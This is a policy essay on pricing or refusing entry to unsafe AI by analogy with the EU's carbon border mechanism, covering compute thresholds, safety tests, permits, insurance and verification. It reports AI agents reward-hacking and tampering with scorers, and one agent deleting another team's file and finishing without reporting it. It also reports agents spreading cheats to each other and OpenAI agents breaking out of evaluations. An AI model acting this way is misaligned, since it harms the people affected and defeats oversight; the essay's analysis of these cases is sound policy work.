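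Compute is more like the weight of steel than the carbon emitted in making it. As Christoph concedes, "Compute is not harm". A charge on compute would reward developers for training smaller models, whether or not they trained them more safely.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which a model's training compute correlates with its error on the training task, the error with its capabilities, and the capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so the connection to compute weakens with each link. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine by other means. CBAM similarly uses the product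 code 7208 37 to decide that a steel coil needs an emissions figure, but not to set the figure.

Even as a filter, training compute now misses some capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a Californian bill of the same year. Such models also do better when they have more time to reason, which uses compute after training. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. According to Ansari, the thresholds set by the EU, a now-revoked US order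 and the UK's emerging code all leave out this later computation.

Heim and Koessler anticipated that the link between compute and risk might weaken, but they expected this to happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other measures. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, likewise defend compute as an easy but imperfect way to identify models that need attention. These are still reasonable arguments for using compute as a filter, since the most powerful models will probably exceed any threshold set today, but they do not support charging for each operation.

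Officials would also have to agree on what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, even though they accept that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much compute. The EU's AI Act suggests counting those improvements too, along with the generation of artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count failed experiments or work repeated after a crash, and whether training ever ends for a model that goes on learning from its users. Governments could settle these questions by decree, as the EU did for heat and electricity, but they would all have to adopt the same rules. Otherwise a model could exceed the threshold in one country but not in another.

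Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, is harder to account for. Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ operations to train. A second developer uses 10²³ operations to generate examples with it, then 10²⁴ to train a small model on them. If the rules count only the second developer's operations, the small model embeds 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If they also count the training of the large model, it embeds about 1.01 × 10²⁶, roughly 90 times as much.

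A mill uses up every steel slab it rolls, but a large model survives distillation and can help to train a thousand smaller ones, so the rule for slabs does not settle how to count the large model's compute. Assigning all of that compute to each small model would count the same operations a thousand times, but ignoring it would make each small model look as if its developer had built it from scratch. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as decoupling a model's capabilities from the original training run. A developer that took the large model's outputs without permission would have good reason not to declare them.

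Training compute has no natural unit of output to which it can be assigned. A steel mill that doubles its output roughly doubles its emissions, but an AI company can serve twice as many customers without any more training. A charge on training compute would have to apply to the model as a whole or be spread over a number of sales that nobody knows in advance.

### Results of safety tests

Test results are a more direct measure of the harm. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

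*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

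| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are less precise than they look. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a charge based on the top of that range would be more than six times as high as one based on the bottom. But the gap between Google's two figures, 8.0% and 62.8%, is too large for any plausible error to explain.

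That gap makes it hard to copy CBAM's default values. If a government set a default for untested Google models by averaging these two scores and adding the EU's 10% mark-up, the default would be 38.9%. Google would have a reason to get Gemini 4 Neon tested, but Gemini 3.8 Flash would look better untested until the mark-up reached about 77%, and the EU's highest mark-up is 30%. A national default would be even cruder, because the best and worst models in the table both come from American-owned companies.

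A buyer can learn something from a company's name, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest scores. But Anthropic's scores range from 4.1% to 14.1%, so a single default for the company could be wrong by a factor of three, which would be hard to defend to whoever had to pay a charge based on it.

A government could base the default for untested models on the worst score instead of the average, as the EU does for inputs of unknown origin. If it treated every untested model as cheating in 62.8% of runs, hardly any developer would gain by avoiding the test. The default would then be a penalty for withholding information rather than an estimate, which may be more sensible for AI.

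Scores from different tests, however, do not combine into one figure. Gray Swan also measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's models did best on that test. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Scientists can express nitrous oxide as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide because they can compare how much each warms the planet, but nobody knows how many points of cheating are as bad as one point of prompt injection. A committee could choose weights for Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks, but its choice would largely decide which model ranked first.

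Two honest laboratories could publish very different figures for the same model, because the result of even a single test depends heavily on how the testers run it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits by other groups had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, although they used different models and divided by different totals. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

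Testers also miss some of the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts it with an automated monitor and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detects and should not be read as absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more consistent, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

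Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. If the tester published them, developers could train their models to pass. But secrecy means that a developer has to take its score on trust, whereas a steel mill can work out its own emissions from a published formula before the verifier arrives.

### When the model changes after the test

A developer or customer can alter a model after it has passed. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious rose from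 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and resembled one another, so the effect in ordinary use might be smaller.

A rule requiring a new test whenever training compute rose by a tenth would miss a change like this. A developer that had published the weights might never learn of the change. Because testing every version would be impractical, Heim and Koessler suggest repeating capability tests from time to time and whenever a changed model amounts to a new family, which would leave some altered models untested.

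A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. A customer may use it to answer questions in a chat window, then give it a web browser, a company's passwords and permission to run code. Ansari observes that capability can come as much from this surrounding software as from the model.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A score from tests on single agents would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

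Officials could approve a configuration instead of a model. The approval would list the version of the weights, the permitted tools, the instructions and perhaps the number of agents working together. This would make the test result more meaningful, but a customer can change any of these in an afternoon. The emissions from making the coil, by contrast, do not depend on what the German buyer does with it.

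### A developer's safety practices

An auditor could assess the developer instead of the model, and might check whether the company tests models before release, who can copy the weights, how quickly it reports incidents, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a training run. The scheme is meant to improve practices like these, so it would be natural to measure them directly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI regulation should cover large developers rather than particular models, and should often focus on their procedures. Some risks are not tied to any one model. For instance, a company might mishandle its algorithmic secrets or fail to notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems. They also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, before there is a finished model to test. They would decide which companies to cover based on something like annual spending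 on AI research or compute, which avoids counting the operations used to train each model.

OpenAI's record in 2026 supports this argument. Its agents broke out of the company's evaluations in July, and in November it released the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved its methods in the meantime, but a buyer who looked only at the November score would have learned nothing about how well the company contained its experiments.

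Practices are much harder to compare than emissions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) refers to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI, and reports that companies are unsure which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Two auditors might agree that a developer has a procedure for reporting incidents but disagree about whether it would work. Practices also can't be added into a single total the way emissions can, because protecting a model's weights well doesn't make up for never testing the model.

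A grade for the whole company also hides differences between its products. A single grade for Google would apply to both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Google may have followed different procedures for them. If it did, an auditor would have to examine each training run separately, and auditing the company would lose much of its convenience.

These failings rule out a charge per unit of unsafe practice, but a standard may still be possible. A government could list what every developer must do and have auditors check each item. The items would not need to be combined into a single number, though governments would still have to agree on which items to include and how well a developer must do on each to pass.

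### The quality of a country's oversight

The last option is jurisdictional certification, which means approving a country's whole system of AI oversight. Other countries, or an international body, would check whether a developer's home country has binding rules, skilled inspectors, the power to demand information and a record of using that power. One decision would cover every developer in that country, and none of them would have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors.

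CBAM's exemption for Swiss goods is similar, but it rests on linked carbon markets with comparable prices. Systems of AI oversight have no common price, and they differ in kind as well as in strictness. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the UK's testing institute should become the regulator, given that this could make it harder for the institute to work with companies. An assessor would have to decide whether expert testers who depend on companies' cooperation are better than a regulator with strong powers and less expertise.

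A country's rules can also change faster than its developers do. Faveri and colleagues describe how the Trump administration revoked the previous government's AI order in January 2025, within days of taking office, and how Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was suspended. A certificate issued a month earlier could have described rules that no longer existed, even though the companies' models had not changed.

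The origin of a model may be unclear too. A company based in California could train one in a data centre in the Gulf and have a subsidiary in Singapore fine-tune it. Customs officers have long had rules for deciding where steel comes from, but for models, governments would first have to agree whether origin depends on where the company is based, where the chips are, or where the people who last changed the weights work.

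## Charging for a safety shortfall or refusing entry

An Indian mill that emits 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel can sell unlimited amounts in the EU, as long as the importer buys certificates at a price based on the EU's carbon auctions. To treat AI developers the same way, a government would have to set a price for a skipped test or poorly secured model weights, and then let developers who pay it keep selling.

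### What a charge does well

A charge rewards every improvement. A mill that cuts its emissions from 3.0 to 2.9 tonnes saves its customer as much as one that cuts from 2.0 to 1.9. A pass mark matters mainly to developers close to it, because those well above it gain nothing by doing better and those well below may not think it worth trying.

A charge also doesn't require a single pass mark, which is useful because the tests are imprecise. If the limit on Gray Swan's cheating test were 5%, chance could decide whether Anthropic could sell Claude Opus 5.5 at all, because the model's confidence interval includes scores on both sides of the limit. With a charge, chance would affect only how much Anthropic paid.

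Revenue from the charge could pay for oversight, but only if the law reserves it for that purpose. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at most $10 million for 2026. The paper adds that tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit payments, so a government could introduce a tax faster than it could build a new inspectorate.

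### Why a safety failure is hard to price

Faivre and Cen also give the case against the tax, which is that a company may treat it as a fee and continue the harmful activity for as long as it is profitable.

A corrective tax should equal the activity's expected harm to others, which nobody can estimate for a catastrophe. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm on that scale, the right charge would be $1.6 billion, but if the chance were one in a million, it would be only $16 million. It is hard to imagine a safety test that could distinguish between those two levels of risk.

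Payment doesn't undo the harm either. Faivre and Cen single out the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards as irreversible, and want taxes to complement other rules, not replace them.

A government that refuses entry doesn't need to put a price on the safety shortfall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for official approval of frontier models, on the ground that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for the threat of lawsuits to make companies bear the risk.

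### Weitzman's condition

The standard economic analysis of this choice is Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which compares two ways for a regulator to get more of something good, such as clean air. The regulator can set a price and let producers decide how much to supply, or it can order a fixed amount. If the regulator knew the producers' costs exactly, both methods would give the same result.

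In practice it has to guess. If costs turn out higher than it expected, a price brings forth too little clean air, while an order brings forth the intended amount at too high a cost. Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. The advantage of a price over an order is approximately

**Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ 2C″²**

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit is worth less than the last. A price does better than an order when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is less steep.

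An invented example shows the size of the effect, though it treats safety as coming in units, which it does not. A regulator expects the next unit of safety to cost a developer $10 million, but the true figure is equally likely to be $8 million or $12 million. Each further unit costs $1 million more than the one before. If the regulator sets a price of $10 million per unit and the true cost is $12 million, the developer stops two units short of the target. If the value of each successive unit falls by only $0.2 million, those two units matter little, and setting a price is better by $1.6 million on average than ordering the developer to meet the target. If the value falls by $3 million per unit, the order is better by $4 million on average.

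Carbon belongs to the first case because greenhouse gases build up over decades, so a year of somewhat higher emissions hardly changes the damage done by the next tonne. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price on greenhouse gases yields several times the expected net benefits of a fixed limit. The EU's carbon market sets a limit, but CBAM certificates have no cap, so importers face only a price.

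AI safety looks more like the second case, at least for the worst harms. Weitzman's examples of steep benefits include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A developer that blocks nine of the ten ways to steal its weights does not get nine-tenths of the protection, because a thief will use the tenth.

The case for any particular pass mark is weaker because nobody knows where the danger point for AI lies. Averaged over all the places it might be, expected harm rises much less steeply than it would at a known danger point. But Weitzman thought that planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer to fix quantities, as "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes", and planners are very unsure of the slopes for AI.

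Two of Weitzman's side remarks also favour refusal. It is difficult to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A regulator that can only run a pass-or-fail check can't charge by the unit, and auditors of AI developers are mostly in that position. Weitzman also showed that prices work better when there are many independent producers, because those with low costs then make most of the cuts in pollution. Only a few companies build frontier models, and extra care at one doesn't make up for neglect at another.

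None of this means that refusing entry is right in general. Kaplow (2002) credits Weitzman and others with persuading economists that either instrument can be better.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

In Weitzman's model, the regulator is unsure about costs. With AI, the regulator and the developer may also disagree about how dangerous the product is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement. In it, a developer can release a system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users before deciding. The system may harm people who never bought it, and the developer is more optimistic about this risk than the rest of society.

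If the government taxes the developer for the damage that actually occurs, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. The government could tax expected damage in advance instead, but it would need to know what the developer really believes to set the right rate, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to get a lower one. In the model, the policy that works is to require a limited trial and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. If nobody can reverse a release, as with published weights, the best policy is to permit some systems and forbid others.

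Even the best tax in the model resembles a ban. At the second stage, it is either zero or the full price of the system, and a tax equal to the full price leaves the developer no reason to sell.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's view of the risk, and their results depend on that choice. By this measure, a regulator that wrongly blocked a useful model would look successful. They also acknowledge that Gans reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a model where a tax set in advance achieves the best outcome. Their case against taxes is therefore strongest where disagreement about risk is wide and developers don't disclose their real views, which seems to describe frontier AI.

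### Compute permits with a risk multiplier

A carbon price is what companies will pay for the last allowance under a cap that politicians chose, not an estimate of climate damage. A government could create a price for AI in the same way, and Christoph proposes doing so with compute.

A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for each run. Independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, so those with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and revenue from auctioning the permits could pay for auditors and testing in countries that lack them.

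Christoph would keep evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses alongside the permits, because compute is only a proxy for harm. He also expects it to be hard to decide which runs count, to stop developers from splitting a run to stay below the threshold, and to keep the monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. He compares the scheme to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier loans even though they face similar problems, and concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none.

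Most of the difficulty is in the multiplier, as another invented example shows. Two developers, North and South, each plan a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At a multiplier of 1, a permit covers 10²⁴ operations, and permits sell for $200,000 each. The bill is

*cost = (operations ÷ 10²⁴) × risk multiplier × permit price*

At a multiplier of 1, each developer would need 100 permits and pay $20 million. North has better safeguards, and South could match them by spending $10 million. The table shows what happens under four sets of multipliers.

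| Multiplier for North | Multiplier for South | North pays | South pays | South saves by matching North | Is it worth $10 million to South? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | $18 million | $24 million | $6 million | No |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | $16 million | $30 million | $14 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | $10 million | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | $24 million | $18 million | Nothing | No |

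The compute and the safeguards are the same in every row. With multipliers of 0.9 and 1.2, South pays the charge and changes nothing. With 0.8 and 1.5, it improves its safeguards. In the last row, the evaluators reverse the ranking of the two developers, so the scheme charges the safer one more. That could easily happen, since the companies rank differently on Gray Swan's tests of cheating and of hidden instructions.

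Christoph prefers compute because it is a physical quantity, whereas regulating what models can do involves subjective judgements. Using the multiplier reintroduces those judgements. In the example, a 10% error in the multiplier changes the bill by the same amount as a 10% error in counting operations, but evaluators will find it much harder to estimate the multiplier to within 10%.

Trading permits adds a further problem. With multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5, the two developers hold 230 permits between them. If North cancels its run and sells its 80 permits to South, South can train with about 1.53 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50% more than before, without becoming any safer. This would be fine for carbon, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable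 ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between them reflects their expected benefits, which is roughly what the risk multiplier is meant to do.

A border charge could match the price set at a permit auction, although Christoph doesn't propose such a charge. A foreign developer that wanted to sell its model could pay what domestic developers paid for their permits, adjusted by its own multiplier.

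*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a broader plan by Larsen and colleagues, under which countries would cap the total production of compute and robots, auction the permits and share the revenue among citizens. The permits would go to the highest bidders, and careful bidders would get no discount.

### A cap on running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, also borrow from the carbon market, but for a different purpose. They would cap the power that large AI companies use for inference (running finished models for customers). They would exempt training because they fear that capping it would damage research.

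Bornstein and Bedi would give companies their allowances for free because they expect companies to move abroad otherwise, which they call "AI leakage". The number of allowances would depend on a company's recent output, measured in operations, and on a benchmark for the power needed per operation. A company that used less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left over to sell.

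They support the idea with a short model. A company chooses how many operations, x, to use. More operations reduce its models' errors, which the paper represents as 1/xᵏ, where k sets how quickly errors fall. Each operation costs an amount a. Without the scheme the company chooses

*x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))*

If it can also buy or sell allowances at a price b per operation, it chooses

*x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))*

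The second figure is always smaller. If k is 1 and the allowance price equals the running cost, the company uses 29% fewer operations. This is the familiar result that people use less of something when it costs more. The size of the cap doesn't appear in either formula because the model takes the allowance price as given. The proof therefore doesn't show how tight a cap must be to have this effect.

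Bornstein and Bedi's proposal has little to do with safety. They want to make AI more efficient, cut its emissions and help smaller companies and academics compete. They worry that a few companies could control very powerful systems, and they mention a refundable deposit for safety. But their allowances take no account of how dangerous a model is, so a reckless developer with efficient chips could earn money by selling allowances to a careful one with inefficient chips.

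### Bonds, insurance and a minimum standard

The deposit deserves more attention than Bornstein and Bedi give it. A developer would pay it in advance and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. A government could require the deposit from foreign developers before they bought chips or sold a model, so that it would have money to seize even if a company had no other assets in the country.

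A bond would fit well with strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier AI, because victims can't see a developer's design and training choices. Under the bill, property damage above $1 billion within twelve months counts as catastrophic. The bill defines the chain of development to include the company that built the original model and companies that later made material changes to it.

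A developer convinced of its own safety expects to get its bond back, so a bond would have the least effect on the overconfident developers that Guerreiro and colleagues worry about. It would also be far too small, since even a $20 billion bond, which few developers could afford, would cover about one eight-hundredth of a $16 trillion disaster.

Compulsory insurance deals with the overconfidence, because the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can inspect their customers, refuse to cover bad practices, charge more for risky ones and pay for safety research. Insurance also leaves customers with less to lose from an accident, so it reduces harm only if the inspections and conditions outweigh that effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours requiring cover only for catastrophic risks.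 Under this proposal, a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would serve the few largest companies, and no developer could meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

But the worst harms would far exceed what insurance can cover. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and accepts that no commercial insurer can cover a risk to human existence. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer that will never pay more than $20 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $30 billion or $16 trillion. Trout replies that precautions against large accidents should also make larger ones less likely, to the extent that they share the same causes. This is plausible for the theft of model weights, but less so for dangers that appear only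 in more capable models.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes to fill the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond's terms would have to define the disaster in advance, which is easier for an earthquake than for an AI system that nobody fully understands.

A government could also refuse entry to developers below a minimum standard and charge those that meet it but fall short of a higher one. Weitzman saw a place for mixing quotas and prices, and gave the example of a quota for fish from a large lake and a price for fish from a small pond. For AI, the minimum could cover the security of model weights and whether a model gives help with biological weapons, where one failure might be disastrous. The charge could cover faults whose harm adds up gradually, such as slow incident reports.

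The same fault can belong in either group. Another team lost a file because of corner-cutting in Gray Swan's tests, but in July corner-cutting led OpenAI's agents to break into another company's systems. Officials would have to sort the faults before knowing how much harm each could do, and defend both a minimum standard and a price. If they could not agree on a price, they could drop the charge and still have a working minimum standard, but a charge without a minimum would admit any developer that could afford it.

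## Verifying a factory's emissions and verifying a training run

A minimum standard for AI developers would achieve little if officials had to take each developer's word that it complied. The EU has the same difficulty with foreign steel mills. Under CBAM, a mill hires an accredited verifier, an independent company that checks its emissions. A mill can legally refuse, but its customers then have to declare the default value for its emissions.

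### Who may verify

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025), a verifier needs approval from a national accreditation body, the organisation that vets testing and certification companies in an EU country. Before approving a company, the body visits its offices, reads a sample of its files and watches its staff at work. The approval lasts up to five years, and the body checks the company every year. Approval covers only certain sectors, so a company approved only for aluminium smelters can't verify a cement works' emissions.

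A verifier based outside the EU can apply to any of these bodies that offers the service. If that body is too busy, the association of accreditation bodies helps the applicant find another, according to European Accreditation's *The EU CBAM and the role of accreditation*. The bodies evaluate one another, and one that fails must stop accrediting until it passes. German officials can therefore accept a report on the Indian mill from a verifier that the Polish body approved.

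The weak point is that the mill chooses and pays the company that checks it. The regulation bars a verifier from sharing owners or managers with the mill, and from helping to design the mill's emissions reporting. A lead auditor who has verified the same plant five years running must stay away from it for three. Before the report goes out, a reviewer who took no part in the work has to read it. And once one verifier has reported on a plant for a given year, no other verifier may do so, which stops the mill from collecting several opinions and submitting the kindest. (It could still drop a strict verifier before the report is finished.)

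### What the verifier checks

The verifier starts with the mill's monitoring plan, which sets out where its emissions come from and how it measures them. Accountancy Europe's *Operationalising The Definitive regime* (2026) explains that the mill must define each production process so that it can monitor the inputs, outputs and emissions. The verifier identifies the figures most likely to be wrong and traces them to their source, such as a meter or a coal invoice. It also compares them with outside data, redoes calculations and asks the mill to explain anything unusual. If the mill bought slabs from another plant and declares their actual emissions, the verifier confirms that an accredited verifier approved that plant's figures.

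*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* requires the verifier to visit a plant in person in the first year. The next year, the verifier may visit by video or not at all, provided that the plant has not changed much and its records are available remotely. The verifier must normally visit a steel mill in person at least every two years, but does not need any authority's permission to skip a visit.

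The verifier can approve the mill's figures if they contain no "material" error. The threshold is 5% of the embedded emissions in a tonne of the product, not counting the normal uncertainty of measuring instruments. For the Indian coil, with emissions of 2.0 tonnes per tonne of steel, that is 0.1 tonnes. Understating emissions by this amount would take €7,536 off the €50,058 bill for 1,000 tonnes, or about 15%, because the importer pays only for emissions above the adjustment while free allocation lasts. The adjustment has its own 5% threshold, and errors in both figures could together cut the bill by a quarter. The mill can't treat the threshold as an allowance, because the verifier must ask it to correct every error it finds and may judge even a small one material.

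The final report gives the plant's total emissions, its output, the emissions per tonne of each product and any errors that remain. It also states whether the verifier has "reasonable assurance" that the figures are right. The regulation defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

If a false emissions figure passes verification, the penalty falls on the importer. A verifier loses its accreditation if it deliberately gives false information or if its managers or verification staff commit fraud. The mill faces the least risk because it is outside the EU's reach, though it may lose customers. A similar rule for AI would penalise a local reseller, which would know even less about a training run than a steel importer knows about a mill.

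### What the trial period showed

Nobody had to verify the emissions figures that importers reported during the trial period, which ended in December 2025. The European Commission's report *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) found that the share of imports reported with actual emissions rose from 8% in late 2023 to about 53% in the second quarter of 2025. For consignments above 1,000 tonnes, the share rose from 25–31% in the early quarters to more than 90%.

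The Commission presents this rise as evidence that importers had learned to get data from their suppliers, but the timing suggests that much of it came from a rule change. In the first three quarters, importers could use default values freely, and about a tenth of imports had actual figures. The share jumped to 46% in the next quarter, once importers had to give actual figures or show that they had tried and failed to get them.

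An actual figure can also be wrong. Some importers confused decimal points with commas, or kilograms with tonnes. The Commission caught many of these mistakes by comparing the reports with customs and trade data, which record the weight of the goods independently. Its preliminary analysis suggests that the share of outlying values fell by more than half. The data therefore probably improved, though a mill could still have reported a false figure that looked plausible.

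Verifiers have been slow to appear. GMK Center reported that the first accreditations were likely around September 2026, and the European Commission (2026) published its guidance for verifiers only on 24 August. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, got its accreditation on 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, announced its own accreditation a week later (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026). An undated table, *State-of-play CBAM accreditation*, lists 24 national bodies that had agreed to accredit verifiers. Only seven had agreed to consider applicants from outside the EU, and only four were already doing so.

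The importers' association EURANIMI complains that verifiers can't start checking a full year's figures until January, which leaves eight or nine months to audit plants worldwide before the first declarations are due (SteelOrbis, *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension*). The association wants a later deadline, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but Luxembourg's government also expects a shortage. Its page *Verification of emission* on environnement.public.lu advises importers to plan their 2026 costs on default values.

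It is a bad sign for AI that the EU began charging for imports before it had verifiers, even though it could recruit companies that already verified European factories for its carbon market.

### Five claims about a training run

AI has no comparable profession to recruit from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the UK and the now-revoked US order all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A verifier of a training run would have to establish that

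1. the developer declared every relevant run;
2. it gave the right amount of compute for each;
3. the model it wants to sell came from the run it declared;
4. the model took the tests the developer cites, with the results it cites;
5. the developer followed the safety practices it describes.

The paper assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI hardware. It labels a method "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table matches the most relevant methods to the five claims.

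| Claim | Method | What it can prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs declared | Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Near-term |
| All runs declared | Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Compute used | Cloud usage logs | Chip-hours bought from one company | Usable now |
| Compute used | Meter on the chip | Operations the chip performed | Requires R&D |
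| Model resulted from the run | Signed training record | That these weights came from this run | Requires R&D |
| Tests taken | Signed hardware record | That a test ran, and its result | Requires R&D |
| Practices followed | On-site inspection | What inspectors see and what the files contain | Usable now |

### Finding undeclared runs

Proving that a developer declared every training run is especially hard. Customs records the weight of a steel mill's exports, even if the mill keeps poor records. The mill also can't declare only its cleanest steel, because the European Commission's rules require it to average the emissions if it makes the same type of steel by two methods. A training run doesn't pass through customs, and a developer could leave a risky one out of its files.

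The verifier could start by counting chips, using a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and keep an entry for it from manufacture to destruction. This is easier for advanced chips than for most goods, because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023. The registry would show who should have each chip, but not whether they had passed it on.

A location check helps with that. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

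*distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a chip replies to a server's message after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Several servers can narrow the area. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing.

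Software can guess whether a computer is training an AI model from its use of power, memory and network connections. One set of classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 19 of the 20 training runs, but also 49 of the 980 other jobs, so most of its alarms are false. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a developer disguises a run.

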